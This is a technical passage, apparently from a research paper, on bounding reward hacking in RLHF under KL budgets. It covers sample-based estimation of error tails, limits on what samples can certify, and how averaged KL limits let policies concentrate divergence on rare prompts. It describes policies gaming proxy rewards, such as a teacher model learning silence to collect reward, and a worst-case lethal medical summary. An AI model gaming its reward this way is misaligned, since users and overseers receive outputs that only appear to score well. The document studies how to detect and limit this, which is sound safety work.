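Quantilizers face the same difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where the trusted distribution comes from and how to choose the acceptable risk. As the share s shrinks, performance seems to improve while the risk grows, until the policy fails, possibly without warning. The paper also points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. Capping the ratio of one agent's action probabilities to those of the trusted distribution therefore does not limit the behavior of the systems it creates.

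In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients during training instead of limiting the likelihood ratio. The penalty steers the policy toward flat regions of the objective. They derive a link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, and find in experiments that smaller gradients go with more accurate rewards. Their method achieved a higher win rate in RLHF, as judged by a GPT model, and prevented policies from hacking an AI judge on mathematics tasks. If the reward is more accurate where the policy ends up, the developer could allow larger changes than a χ² limit would. But a gradient penalty does not cap the likelihood ratio, so using the bounds above still requires measuring a divergence after training.

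## Estimating the log-moment generating function from samples

Both ψ and the moments in the Hölder bounds describe the reference policy's errors, which a developer can learn about only by sampling. Rare, large errors make ψ hard to estimate from samples.

### The plug-in estimate

The natural procedure starts by drawing n responses from the reference policy. They can all answer one prompt or, if K is an average over prompts, come from the same mix of prompts. The developer scores each response with the proxy and with the best available stand-in for the true reward, such as expert ratings, hidden tests or a much larger reward model. Subtracting gives errors e₁ to eₙ with mean ē, and then

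ψ̂(λ) = log [(1/n) · Σ exp(λ(eᵢ − ē))].

The estimated bound is the smallest value of (K + ψ̂(λ))/λ over positive λ. This is a plug-in estimate, meaning it replaces the true averages in the formula with sample averages.

The estimate needs a stand-in for the true reward because, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, preference labels typically do not reveal a reward model's error against the true reward. Random noise in the stand-in does little harm. If a rating equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero for each output, the noise raises the average of exp(λe), so the bound comes out too high. An error that the proxy and the stand-in share is more serious, because it cancels out of e and makes the bound too low.

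Even with perfect ratings, the plug-in estimate is the exact worst case for a reference policy that picks at random among the n sampled responses, not for the true reference policy. If a developer draws 20 summaries from the running example, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them is the invented summary D. With a sample of 11 A's, 6 B's and 3 C's, the estimated bound at K = 0.286 is 0.50, which is below the tuned policy's excess error of 0.80. The correct bound is 0.84.

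The estimate is also too low on average at any sample size. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a sample average tends to fall below the log of the true average. Choosing the λ that gives the smallest result lowers the estimate further.

The estimate also has a ceiling, because no reweighting of the sample can have an average error above the largest one in it. A policy that always gives the response with the largest error has a KL divergence of log n nats from the uniform distribution over the n responses. Once K reaches log n, the estimate therefore equals the largest sampled error minus the mean. With 3,000 responses this happens at about 8 nats, so a budget of 80 nats gives the same estimate.

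The table gives the average estimate at K = 10 for three error distributions. Every sample size is below e¹⁰, so every estimate is at its ceiling.

| Responses sampled | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Centred exponential | Power law, t⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 27.7 |
| 22,000 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 36.4 |
| Correct bound | 4.5 | 12.6 | infinite |

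In the last column the true value is infinite, but the estimate is always finite. How fast its ceiling rises with the number of samples depends on the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that for tails like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, the expected largest of n draws grows like (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = ½, increasing n from a thousand to a million roughly quadruples this expected maximum.

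### Why about exp(K) samples

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from draws from another, weighting each draw by the likelihood ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting an accurate estimate needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. The estimate is accurate with far more draws than this, and with far fewer it is inaccurate with high probability.

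One of their theorems covers the normalizing constant of an exponentially tilted distribution, and E₀[exp(λe)] is the normalizing constant of π_λ. Estimating it from reference samples therefore takes about exp(K) draws, where K is the KL divergence of π_λ from the reference. At the λ that minimizes the bound, K equals the developer's KL budget, so a budget of 8 nats requires about 3,000 responses and a budget of 10 nats about 22,000.

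*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) independently derives an exponential sample-size requirement and proposes a measure of effective sample size. The measure is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the draws' normalized weights and equal weights. For the plug-in estimate at its best λ, that divergence is K, so the effective sample size is n/e^K. At 8 nats, ten thousand responses have an effective sample size of about three.

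The rule gives only an order of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate converges if and only if the likelihood ratio of an output drawn from the target, divided by n, goes to zero in probability. With Gaussian error at K = 10, the log-ratio under the tilted policy has mean 10 and standard deviation 4.5. Half of E₀[exp(λe)] thus comes from outputs with ratios above 22,000, and a sample of 22,000 outputs has only an 8 percent chance of containing one. Covering 90 percent of the expectation takes at least about 7 million outputs.

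The estimate of the bound is less wrong than the estimate of the average, because taking the logarithm and dividing by λ shrink the mistake. For Gaussian error, 22,000 responses give a bound of 4.0 instead of the true 4.5. For exponential error, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 12.6, which is more than K, so the exp(K) rule is no longer useful. Covering 90 percent of the average would take about 300 billion responses.

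### Error bars that mislead

*Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) shows when a developer can rely on the standard error of the estimate to reveal the problem. For unbounded errors, there is a threshold λ that depends on the sample size and the tail. Beyond it, the largest sampled error dominates the sum, and ψ̂ becomes a straight line whose slope is set by that error. The usual standard error is valid only up to half the threshold, because the variance of exp(λe) depends on the average of exp(2λe).

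For Gaussian errors, the threshold corresponds to a KL budget of about log n. The KL of a tilt grows with λ², so half the threshold corresponds to a quarter of that budget. With 10,000 responses, the estimate is usable up to about 9 nats, but its ordinary error bars are reliable only up to 2.3 nats. Between those budgets, Rohwer and colleagues recommend splitting the sample into batches, estimating ψ on each, and using the spread of the estimates to gauge the error.

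Their other cases are less encouraging:

- For exponential errors with mean 1, the threshold stays at λ = 1 however many responses the developer draws. Half of it corresponds to a budget of 0.31 nats.
- For power-law errors the threshold is zero, so no positive λ gives a meaningful estimate.
- For bounded errors convergence can be very fast. With an error that equals 1 in 40 percent of cases and 0 otherwise, 20 draws gave an accurate curve.

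The last result depends on the worst error being common. If the error equals 1 only once in ten thousand responses and is otherwise 0, 20 draws will almost certainly all be zero, and the estimated curve and its error bars will be zero too. The 2015 paper *Estimating large deviation rate functions* proves that estimates of this type converge in probability, but a developer can't tell from a limit theorem whether a particular sample is large enough.

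Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance is not a reliable sign of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. In their example, the draws are the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, a KL divergence of 8.2 nats. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a million draws, although the estimate had not converged.

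They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if that average is small, say below 0.01. For ψ̂ the weights are exp(λeᵢ). The check catches an estimate that rests on a few extreme sampled responses, but they give an example where it fails. The reference picks uniformly among N points, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A sample much smaller than N probably misses that point, so all its weights are equal and the estimate easily passes the check. A sample can miss a single lethal summary among ordinary ones in the same way.

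### Why no assumption-free bound exists

Suppose the reference policy writes some terrible output once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of not containing it. Yet a tuned policy with a KL of 1 nat from the reference can write it in about 12 percent of its responses. If the proxy error on that output is B, the excess error is about 0.12 · B, and a sample that doesn't contain the output gives no limit on B.

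A better estimator cannot avoid this. Suppose a procedure takes n sampled errors and returns an upper limit on the worst excess error at some budget, and the limit is correct with 95 percent confidence for every possible error distribution. Change any error distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability s the error is B instead. With probability (1 − s)ⁿ the sample contains no changed response, and the procedure returns what it would have returned before. As B grows, the true worst case exceeds any finite limit, so the procedure must return a finite limit with probability at most 0.05/(1 − s)ⁿ. Since s can be arbitrarily small, a valid procedure must return infinity at least 95 percent of the time, even for a proxy that never errs.

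*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) uses a similar construction to limit how large a KL divergence anyone can certify from N samples of the second distribution, even with complete knowledge of the first. The proof mixes a 1/N share of the first distribution into the second, which makes the divergence at most log N. N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from the added share. Hence a lower bound on the divergence that holds with confidence 1 − δ for all distributions must fall below log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

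Certifying a KL divergence through the Donsker–Varadhan formula and capping the excess error both require an upper bound on the log of an average exponential. The log n ceiling on the plug-in estimate is therefore a general limit on what one can learn about a KL divergence from n samples.

A developer can still measure K despite this result, because they can compute the exact log-ratio of every sampled response. However, Tang and colleagues describe how training code often clips each log-ratio to a fixed range for stability, and the average of the clipped values can understate K.

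### With a known maximum error

A bound becomes possible if the developer can guarantee that no error exceeds some B. The guarantee has to come from the scales themselves, for example a proxy with a cap and a true reward with a floor. Let M be the largest error in the sample. With 95 percent confidence, the reference produces errors above M with probability at most 3/n, because n draws would otherwise have had less than a 5 percent chance of missing them all. Let q be the highest probability to which K nats can raise an event of probability 3/n. Every policy within the budget then satisfies

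average error ≤ M + q · (B − M).

Subtracting the reference's average error turns this into a bound on the excess error. The table gives q, the share of the tuned policy's responses that could come from the region the sample missed.

| Responses sampled | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 27% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 11% | 68% |

At 1 nat, a thousand times as much data still leaves the share above a third of its original value, because the share depends on the logarithm of the unseen region's probability. Lowering B helps in direct proportion.

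This formula is crude for small budgets because it treats every response as having an error of at least M. A finer version sorts the sampled errors, removes the smallest ones and replaces them with B. At 95 percent confidence, the share to replace is √(log 20/(2n)), or 1.2 percent for 10,000 responses. Running the plug-in procedure on the altered sample then gives a valid limit on the average error. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between a sample's distribution and the true one at every point at once. The limit holds for all λ together, so the developer may pick λ after seeing the data.

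If the 10,000 responses match the true frequencies of the four summaries and the developer knows that B = 3, the altered sample gives 0.92 at K = 0.286, compared with the exact value of 0.84. Uncertainty in the reference's average adds at most another 0.05. If the developer knows only that B is at most 100, the altered sample gives more than 16, and the cruder formula is better because it gives 9.3.

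Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average of exp(λe) gives a margin that scales with the range of the exponential. With errors between 0 and 3 and λ = 4, the exponential ranges up to about 160,000, so the margin is useless at ordinary sample sizes. McAllester and Stratos found that an earlier proof of fast convergence for a KL estimator wrongly used the range of the function at this step instead of the range of its exponential.

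The number of prompts in the sample also matters. For rewards between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove a sampling bound with one term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. At 95 percent confidence and 100 prompts, that term is 0.15 before a multiplier for the KL penalty, however many responses the developer draws per prompt.

Best-of-n selection is much easier to certify than a general policy at the same KL. It makes no response more than n times as likely, so for best-of-64 and a sample of 10,000, at most 1.9 percent of selected responses can come from the unseen region. An arbitrary policy with the same KL, 3.17 nats, could reach 48 percent. In a related lemma in *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if two reward models differ only in the true quality of their top-scoring share δ of responses, best-of-n performs almost equally well under both until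 n is around 1/δ. They conclude that no finite pool of responses can show that quality keeps rising once n exceeds the pool's size.

### What measured tails look like

Kwa and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the tails of reward models. They scored the 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. On these strings, a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B again gave approximately normal scores. The results for the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than normal and an outlier.

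Kwa and colleagues also used Hill plots. The Hill estimator averages how far the logs of the largest observations lie above the log of a cutoff. For a power-law tail t^(−a), it settles at 1/a as the cutoff rises. On the chat model's responses it never settled, which gives no sign of a heavy tail. On random strings it was about 0.20 for the highest values, which would match a t⁻⁵ tail. They read this as consistent with light tails.

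A Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence either way, since a Gaussian centred at zero gives about 0.16 for values more than two standard deviations out. Adding a constant to every observation also changes the estimate. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so in a finite sample part of the Hill plot's shape is arbitrary too.

The best string Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search was too improbable to justify the KL needed to produce it, but their search maximized the score without regard to probability. Searching for outputs with a high ratio of error to negative log-probability would be a stronger test. They also acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

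These measurements are also limited because they concern the proxy reward instead of the error, and because the sample has 16,000 scores. The log of 16,000 is 9.7, so the sample carries almost no information about budgets near or above 10 nats. Its ordinary error bars would become unreliable at around 2.4 nats even if the scores were exactly Gaussian.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple use the covariance formula for tilted policies to estimate, from reference samples, how much reward an optimal policy would gain and at what KL. They tested the estimators on a one-billion-parameter summarization model and a seven-billion-parameter chat model tuned for safety. The estimates usually leveled off with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but more slowly when the KL penalty was weak. They used 10,000 responses per prompt for their curve of best reward against KL, and they list slow convergence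 at large KL as a limitation.

A curve that has leveled off has not necessarily converged, because a rare output doesn't affect the estimate until it is sampled. Their KL estimate also cannot exceed the log of the sample size, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 responses. At that limit, the estimated best gain is the highest score in the sample minus the average, and best-of-10,000 also returns the highest of 10,000 scores. The close match they report between best-of-n and the optimum therefore follows from the estimation method near the limit, whatever the tail looks like, but at a KL of a few nats it is real evidence that best-of-n is close to optimal.

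Gui and colleagues come closer to measuring the error because they use tasks where a program can check correctness. If the true reward for a wrong answer is 0, the proxy's score for that answer is its error, up to the proxy's choice of scale. They recommend plotting the log of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A curve that keeps steepening indicates a tail lighter than exponential, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, and a flattening curve indicates a heavy tail.

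They examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that failures in the top scores were rare and all in code generation. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given the question, no combination of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline in correctness as selection tightened. On competition mathematics, the 1 percent of answers that one reward model, Tulu, scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when it was given the question, but 3.1 points less often than average when it was not.

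The result is reassuring for KL budgets up to the log of the pool size, which is 3.5 nats for 32 responses and 5.5 for 256, but it gives little information about larger budgets. In their simulations, errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, produced no decline in quality up to best-of-512. In theory, quality must eventually fall back to the average, but with such a thin power-law tail the decline begins far outside the simulated range.

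### Extrapolating to rare outputs

When an event is too rare to appear in samples, a developer can estimate its probability by extrapolation or search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two by estimating how often random inputs lead small transformers to produce a given rare output. The search method looks for inputs that produce the output and corrects for how unlikely they are. The extrapolation method fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the scores from which it picks the next token, and uses the far tail to estimate the output's probability. The search method was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling.

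*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, defined by increasing score levels, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. The estimates tend to be too high for rare events, which is better for a safety bound than being too low. The paper attributes this bias to heavy-tailed structure in the model's activations that the method's preprocessing does not remove.

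Other work extrapolates across prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test query by how likely it is to elicit a behavior. It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logs of their survival probabilities, then extends the line to estimate the highest score expected in a much larger deployment. The paper warns that the evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates the risk of each query, then the chance that a deployment includes a query above some risk level. If one query in 10,000 is above that level, a deployment of 10,000 queries has a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

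The same line-fitting could apply to proxy errors. A straight line on a plot of log-survival against error indicates an exponential tail, and ψ is finite only for λ below the magnitude of its slope. At large budgets the bound is roughly K divided by that magnitude. Even the best unbiased estimate of the slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the bound has a similar relative uncertainty.

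An output's probability can be estimated much more roughly than its proxy error. Suppose an output's true probability is one in 100,000 and the estimate is ten times too low. The calculated maximum probability that a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat could give it then falls only from 12 percent to 10 percent. If the estimate of its proxy error is ten times too low, its contribution to the bound is also ten times too low. It is therefore more important to measure how large the worst outputs' errors are than how rare those outputs are.

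Estimating the probability of a specified output works only for outputs that someone has thought to specify. Fitting a line to the errors avoids that requirement but assumes that the worst errors follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones. Errors from padding and overconfidence may well follow it, since both vary by degree. A wrong dose in a medical summary may not necessarily fit the pattern, because we can't tell from mildly overrated summaries how often wrong doses occur or how much harm they do.

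## Spending an averaged KL budget on the worst prompts

Developers usually limit the average KL over prompts. Mroueh writes the training problem this way, as do Aouad and colleagues. An average of 2 nats can mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 200 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others.

### One λ for every prompt

Write K_x for the KL divergence on prompt x, and ψ_x for the log-MGF of the reference policy's errors on that prompt. The change-of-measure bound holds on each prompt for any positive λ. Using the same λ everywhere and averaging over prompts gives

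excess error ≤ (K + average of ψ_x(λ)) / λ,

and the best bound uses the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

A policy reaches this bound by tilting the reference toward the error with the same λ on every prompt. Prompt x then receives

K_x = λψ_x′(λ) − ψ_x(λ)

nats, and its average error rises by ψ_x′(λ). The strength has to be the same everywhere because an extra nat on a prompt tilted with strength λ adds 1/λ units of error. If two equally common prompts had different strengths, moving a little KL to the one with the smaller λ would raise the average error without using more budget.

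Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) derived the same formula in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* for training simulated robots, with the situations a robot meets in place of prompts. They limited the average KL between the new policy and the previous one, and found one temperature, equal to 1/λ, for all situations by minimizing a function that averages the logarithms.

### One risky prompt in a hundred

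If the errors on prompt x are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_x, the prompt receives λ²σ_x²/2 nats, so KL goes to prompts in proportion to their error variance. The largest excess error is

√(2K · average of σ_x²).

Suppose σ is 1 on 99 percent of prompts and 10 on the other 1 percent, and the KL budget averages 2 nats per prompt. The average variance is 1.99, so λ is 1.42 and the average excess error is 2.82. Each prompt with σ = 1 gets about 1 nat. Each prompt with σ = 10 gets about 100 nats, and its error rises by 142. These 1 percent of prompts contribute about half of the average excess error.

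The table compares this with a limit of 2 nats on every prompt. In its lower half, the risky prompts have an exponentially distributed error with the same standard deviation of 10.

| Error on the risky 1% | Limit of 2 nats | KL, ordinary prompts | KL, risky prompts | Excess error, ordinary | Excess error, risky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | on the average | 1.0 | 100 | 1.4 | 142 | 2.82 |
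| Gaussian | on every prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2.18 |
| Exponential | on the average | 0.005 | 200 | 0.1 | 2,048 | 20.6 |
| Exponential | on every prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 35 | 2.33 |

For Gaussian errors, replacing an averaged KL limit with a limit on every prompt lowers the average error by less than a quarter but cuts the error on the risky prompts by a factor of seven. The shape of the tail matters much more, since changing it on one prompt in a hundred multiplies the worst average error by seven under an averaged limit but raises it by only 7 percent under a limit on every prompt.

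An averaged limit therefore depends on the part of the tail that developers know least about. An error of 142 on the risky prompts is 14 standard deviations above their mean. Checking that the errors are still Gaussian there would take about e^100, or 10^43, responses, whereas a rough check at 2 nats takes a few dozen at most.

If the risky prompts have heavy-tailed errors, ψ_x(λ) is infinite on them for every positive λ, so the average of ψ_x(λ) is also infinite if they have any positive probability. A policy can copy the reference on all other prompts and use the whole KL budget on these. Limiting the KL on each prompt does not help, because any positive KL allows unlimited error on the risky prompts.

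Even when the proxy error is bounded, a policy within an averaged KL budget can do disastrous things on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks about a medicine, and on those prompts the reference writes a lethal summary once in a million responses. A tuned policy that always writes that summary on those prompts, and otherwise copies the reference, has a KL of 13.8 nats on the medical prompts but only 0.0138 nats on average, less than 1 percent of a 2-nat budget. With a limit of 2 nats on every prompt, the chance of a lethal summary on a medical prompt could still reach 18 percent.

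### Why the bound averages the logarithms

A developer might instead pool the errors from all prompts, average exp(λe) over the whole pool and take one logarithm. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the pooled bound is valid, but it can be far too high. In the Gaussian example, the pooled bound is 8.67 instead of 2.82.

The pooled formula is the exact worst case for a different problem, in which the policy can also change which prompts arrive. At 8.67, the policy raises the share of risky prompts from 1 percent to about 31 percent. A chatbot can't do this, because users choose the prompts. Some reinforcement learning methods do optimize over both situations and actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues contrast one of these, the older relative entropy policy search, with their own method, which holds the distribution of situations fixed. *V-MPO* (2019) also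 limits KL over the joint distribution.

Pooling also counts differences in reward level between prompts as error, even though a learned reward's level is arbitrary on each prompt. If those levels have a standard deviation of 5 and the errors within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled bound at 2 nats is 10.2, while the correct bound is 2. Subtracting each prompt's mean error before pooling fixes this problem but not the first.

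Pooled errors can look heavy-tailed even when no prompt has heavy-tailed errors. A Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail, but it is also a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Pooled errors could follow it because each prompt has Gaussian errors with its own variance, or because every prompt has that t distribution. The worst excess error at 2 nats is 3.46 in the first case and infinite in the second, although a histogram of all the errors looks the same in both.

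Telling risky prompts from safe ones takes many responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, the sampled error equals its own mean, so every estimated ψ_x is zero and the estimated bound falls to zero as λ grows. With eight responses per prompt, the estimated excess error on the risky Gaussian prompts is at most about 14 at any budget, while the true value is 142. Adding more prompts does not remove this bias. A developer with few responses per prompt is better off sorting prompts into classes, such as medical and other questions, and pooling the centred errors within each class. The resulting bound is looser than the exact one, but it uses enough data to be informative at small budgets.

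### What ordinary training does with the budget

A policy trained on the proxy allocates KL by the same rule, with the proxy score in place of the error. The objective that Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyze has one penalty coefficient for all prompts, so its optimum tilts the reference with the same strength λ on each prompt. The policy therefore uses the most KL on prompts where the reference's proxy scores vary most.

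With pass-or-fail rewards the pattern is less obvious. The table shows a tilt of strength 5 on prompts of different difficulty.

| Reference's pass rate | Tuned pass rate | KL on the prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.06 |

The budget goes mainly to prompts that the reference passes occasionally. On some of these, every answer the checker accepts may be wrong. If the reference gives such an answer once in a hundred tries, tuning raises the error on that prompt by 0.59.

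Whether a per-prompt KL limit would be better than an averaged one depends on why scores vary. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1 on ordinary prompts. On the other 1 percent of prompts, either the error or the true reward has variance 100. Both policies in the table maximize the proxy with a KL budget of 2 nats.

| What varies widely on 1% of prompts | Limit of 2 nats | Proxy gain | True gain | Excess error |
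|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error | on the average | 3.46 | 1.16 | 2.30 |
| The error | on every prompt | 3.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| The true reward | on the average | 3.46 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| The true reward | on every prompt | 3.00 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The averaged limit always gives the higher proxy score. It gives more true reward only if the widely spread scores reflect real differences in quality, and the proxy scores alone are not enough to tell whether they do. A developer who knows where the proxy is reliable could allow more KL there. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes something similar for DPO, setting the penalty strength for each preference pair by how reliable the preference is.

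### Limits on each prompt

Best-of-n limits the KL on every prompt. Mroueh derives the ceiling, log n − (n − 1)/n, for each prompt before averaging, so the best of 19 responses uses at most 2.0 nats on any prompt. In the example with Gaussian errors, even if the proxy ranked responses by error alone, the best of 19 would raise the error by 1.8 on ordinary prompts and 18 on risky ones, or 2.01 on average. It would make the lethal summary at most 19 times as likely, so the chance of that summary on a medical prompt would stay below 2 in 100,000.

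Researchers often compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL. Yang and colleagues define the optimal policy with a KL limit on each prompt, but note that empirical studies plot reward against KL averaged over prompts. Two policies at the same point on such a plot can behave very differently on their worst prompts.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) derives a guarantee of policy improvement that needs a KL limit in every state, then limits the average KL instead as a "heuristic approximation". The paper reports similar performance with either limit on its test tasks, but this doesn't show how the two limits compare in rare situations where the reward is wrong.

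The same substitution appears in language-model training. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guarantee that depends on the largest KL on any prompt, then replaces that maximum with a batch average "for tractability". *QUATRO* (2026) instead limits the KL on each prompt, with a separate penalty strength for each. Both methods measure KL from the policy before the latest update, so neither limits the distance from the original model over a whole run.

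A separate KL limit on each prompt also has a drawback, because an optimizer that maximizes only the proxy will use the full allowance on every prompt where scores differ at all. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, with proxy scores that differ by a standard deviation of 0.01, using 2 nats takes a tilt of strength 200 and mostly amplifies noise. *QUATRO* describes this as an advantage, since prompts with more concentrated rewards receive "sharper updates". Using one penalty coefficient for all prompts and also capping the KL on each would avoid this problem. For the worst-case policy with Gaussian errors, keeping λ at 1.42 and capping every prompt at 2 nats gives an average excess error of 1.60, and ordinary prompts still use about 1 nat.

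### Measuring the spread

No published study appears to break down a tuned model's KL from its reference by prompt. The closest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who grouped problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct and tracked how far the probabilities of correct answers moved from their values under the previous policy. The probabilities moved furthest on problems the model rarely solved, and this movement kept growing during training.

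The method lets the policy change the probability of rare correct answers to hard problems more. For one small model, this raised the pass rate on a 2024 competition mathematics test to 17.9 percent, from 16.2 percent with the same clipping range applied uniformly. The larger change helps if the checker is right. But the probability of a wrong answer that fools the checker on a hard problem can change just as much, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish it from a rare correct one.

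Developers could estimate the spread of K_x across prompts with little compute, because the log-ratios of sampled responses to prompt x average K_x. Under a Gaussian tilt, the standard deviation of these log-ratios is √(2K_x), which is 14 when K_x is 100 and 1.4 when it is 1, so one response per prompt would usually separate the two groups in the example. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compares the standard deviations of several estimators prompt by prompt. Its preferred estimator, which is more precise, replaces the log-ratio of each sampled token with the average over the whole vocabulary. In the paper's training experiments, this estimator gave more consistent rewards and KL values across runs.

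If the developer measures K_x, they can apply the bound to each prompt separately and average the results. In the Gaussian example, if K_x is measured at 2 nats on every prompt, the bound on the excess error is 2.18 instead of 2.82, even though nobody enforced a per-prompt limit.

Sampling the right prompts is harder. In the example, a batch of 64 prompts has a 53 percent chance of containing no risky ones, and its average KL is then about 1 nat instead of 2. Kwa and colleagues note that it is common to adjust the penalty to keep the measured KL at a target. A controller that does this would reduce the penalty after such a batch.

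### Tokens and the steps of an agent's run

The KL divergence on one prompt is itself a sum over tokens. By the chain rule,

K_x = average under π of (KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + …),

where the KL at a token compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the text so far. The average runs over the text that the tuned policy writes.

The policy determines the earlier tokens in a response but not the prompt. It can use KL once to reach a passage where exploiting errors takes little additional KL, so the bound must average exp(λe) over whole responses before taking the logarithm. Averaging logarithms over token positions, as one does over prompts, would give a bound that is too low because it ignores this strategy.

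A per-token KL limit hides concentrated divergence in the same way as a limit averaged over prompts. Making the lethal summary certain takes 13.8 nats, which averages only 0.0138 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model concentrated its KL budget. They trained the model to play a teacher talking to a student, played by the untuned model, and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. When they used a constant penalty per token, either the reward swamped it or the model learned nothing, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL total for the whole conversation.

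With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token transcript, less than 0.08 nats per token, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which the teacher could collect repeatedly. Most of the KL went into the first few replies, because once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, the untuned model also gave further silence a high probability. The teacher then used more KL on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to move toward silence.

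GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned teacher's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85 percent. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token.

Newer training methods control KL at the level of tokens in several ways:

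- *TROLL* (2025) limits the KL at every token, measured from the previous policy. This stops a single token from taking the whole budget, but small amounts add up. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the chance of a lethal summary builds up gradually over the response, 10 nats can raise it from one in a million to 76 percent.
- *ARES* (2025) sums KL over tokens and gives less weight to tokens in chosen reasoning passages. If no weight is below ρ, the true K can be as much as 1/ρ times the weighted budget, and the bound needs the true K.
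- *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the penalty with a token's position, and treats the choice as one of allocating KL among tokens.
- *EPIC* (2026) tracks the ratio for the whole text so far, but uses its geometric mean per token so that long texts do not produce extreme values.

Jia and colleagues also clip the geometric mean of the token probability ratios over the whole response, which can stay close to 1 even when one token's probability changes greatly. If one token in a 3,000-token response becomes 1,000 times as likely and the rest do not change, the geometric mean is 1.0023. The tightest upper limit they set for their mathematics model is 1.003, so their clipping would not affect this change.

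For an agent, a run alternates between its actions and replies from its environment, such as search results or a user's next message. Both policies run in the same environment, so the probabilities of the replies cancel in the likelihood ratio and only the actions contribute to K.

The worst case must still treat the environment's replies and the policy's actions differently. The calculation starts from λe at the end of each possible run and works backwards. It takes a plain average over the environment's possible replies, but for each action it averages the exponentials under the reference and takes the logarithm. The value at the start of the run, minus λ times the reference's average error, replaces ψ. The bound averages logarithms over prompts because a prompt is the environment's first move.

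Treating the whole run as the agent's choice gives a valid but pessimistic bound. Suppose a trading agent's proxy adds to its score a market move that the agent cannot influence and that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Under this bound, 0.69 nats would be enough to raise the expected error from 0 to 1. The backward calculation gives zero excess error at any budget.

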